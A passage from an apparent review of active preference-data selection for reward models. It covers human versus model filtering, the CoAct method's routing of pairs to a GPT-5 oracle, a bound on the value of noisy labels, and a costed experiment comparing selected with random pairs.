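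Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with different kinds of filtering to separate the effects of human and AI judgement. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, and showing those models similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9. Filtering by people instead raised the score by 2.3 points. All these variants filtered the same random sample of pairs, so they measure the quality of the judgements but don't show whether searching for pairs near the reward model's errors was better than picking pairs at random.

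A further test varied what the human annotators had to work with.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new pairs | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two completions | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full instructions | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each group of annotated pairs came from a different subset of the data, and scores from those subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before annotation. The 0.4-point gain from plain human judgements could therefore be noise, while the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is clearly larger. The full procedure required annotators to look up facts and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Because these labels take more work, a good selection rule can save a developer more.

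### Routing between a model's own labels and an oracle

Liu and colleagues sent the cases the reward model handled poorly to language models. A developer could instead keep the labels that a model probably gets right and pay people for the rest, as RLTHF does. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this for mathematics and science problems as collaboration between people and AI, but the labeller in its main experiments was GPT-5, which also saw the correct answers. The paper calls GPT-5 an *oracle*, a machine-learning term for a labeller that the method treats as reliable.

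In each round, the policy writes eight answers to a problem. CoAct takes an answer with the most common final result as the winner and one with the least common result as the loser. If few of the eight answers agree, CoAct may send the pair to the oracle for labelling. It also sends some pairs on which most answers agree, choosing problems unlike those the policy has already solved. In the fourth round on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the oracle rejected 83% of CoAct's labels on these high-agreement pairs. A rule that sent the oracle only low-agreement pairs would have missed the rejected labels.

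The policy trains on the oracle's labels, its own remaining confident labels, and labels on new problems it writes. The table gives the accuracy of Llama3-8B after four rounds of 300 oracle labels each.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Entropy and preference certainty | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| CoAct's selection, oracle labels only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
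| Full CoAct | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

Full CoAct did best on all three tasks. On GSM8K, it beat random selection's final score after two rounds, with half as many oracle labels. But when Xu and colleagues removed the self-labelled pairs and the new problems, CoAct's selection did no better than random on MATH and worse than the entropy-based rule on all three tasks. Most of CoAct's advantage therefore came from training on additional pairs that needed no oracle label.

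Xu and colleagues' version of APL, the entropy-based rule, beat random selection in five of six combinations of task and model. Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for APL, but they did not test reasoning problems. The two versions may also differ, because Xu and colleagues describe theirs as favouring pairs with an uncertain preference, while the original favours pairs that the policy ranks confidently.

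Xu and colleagues also prove a bound that shows when adding noisy labels should help. In this bound, $N_{\text{AI}}$ labels with an error rate of $\epsilon$ count as much as $N_{\text{AI}}(1-2\epsilon)^2$ labels without errors, so a self-label that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.36 of a perfect one. By the same formula, a human label is worth 0.10 on the close pair in the voting example and 0.50 on the clearer one. The formula assumes random errors, but a model that gets a type of problem wrong makes the same error repeatedly, and more of its labels wouldn't correct it.

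GPT-5 couldn't see the correct answers but did about as well as an oracle. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that strong language models can replace human labellers. But no person labelled the pairs for comparison, and the three tasks have answers that anyone can check. The result is only weak evidence that models can replace people in judging style, tone or advice.

### Missing comparisons with random pairs

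OpenAI's earlier pipelines largely avoided choosing pairs by having people judge every completion in a small pool. A developer with 100 completions per prompt can't do this and has to choose which two completions to show people. Skywork-Reward-V2 shows that careful human judgements can improve a very large dataset, but it doesn't show how much a developer gains by choosing which pairs people judge.

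To measure that gain, a developer would have to send selected and random pairs to the same labellers during the same weeks. At $0.67 per label, 5,000 labels of each kind would cost $6,700 in total. The developer would then train a policy on each set and have people compare the two policies' answers. About 800 comparisons, costing about another $540, would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Because win rates can vary by two or three points between training runs, the developer would also need several runs on each set, which could reuse the same labels.

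Labelling some random pairs would be useful even if selection worked well. Selected pairs are unusual by design, so a reward model's accuracy on them doesn't show how accurate it will be on ordinary completions. A developer who labels only selected pairs has no human-labelled sample for measuring its accuracy on ordinary ones.
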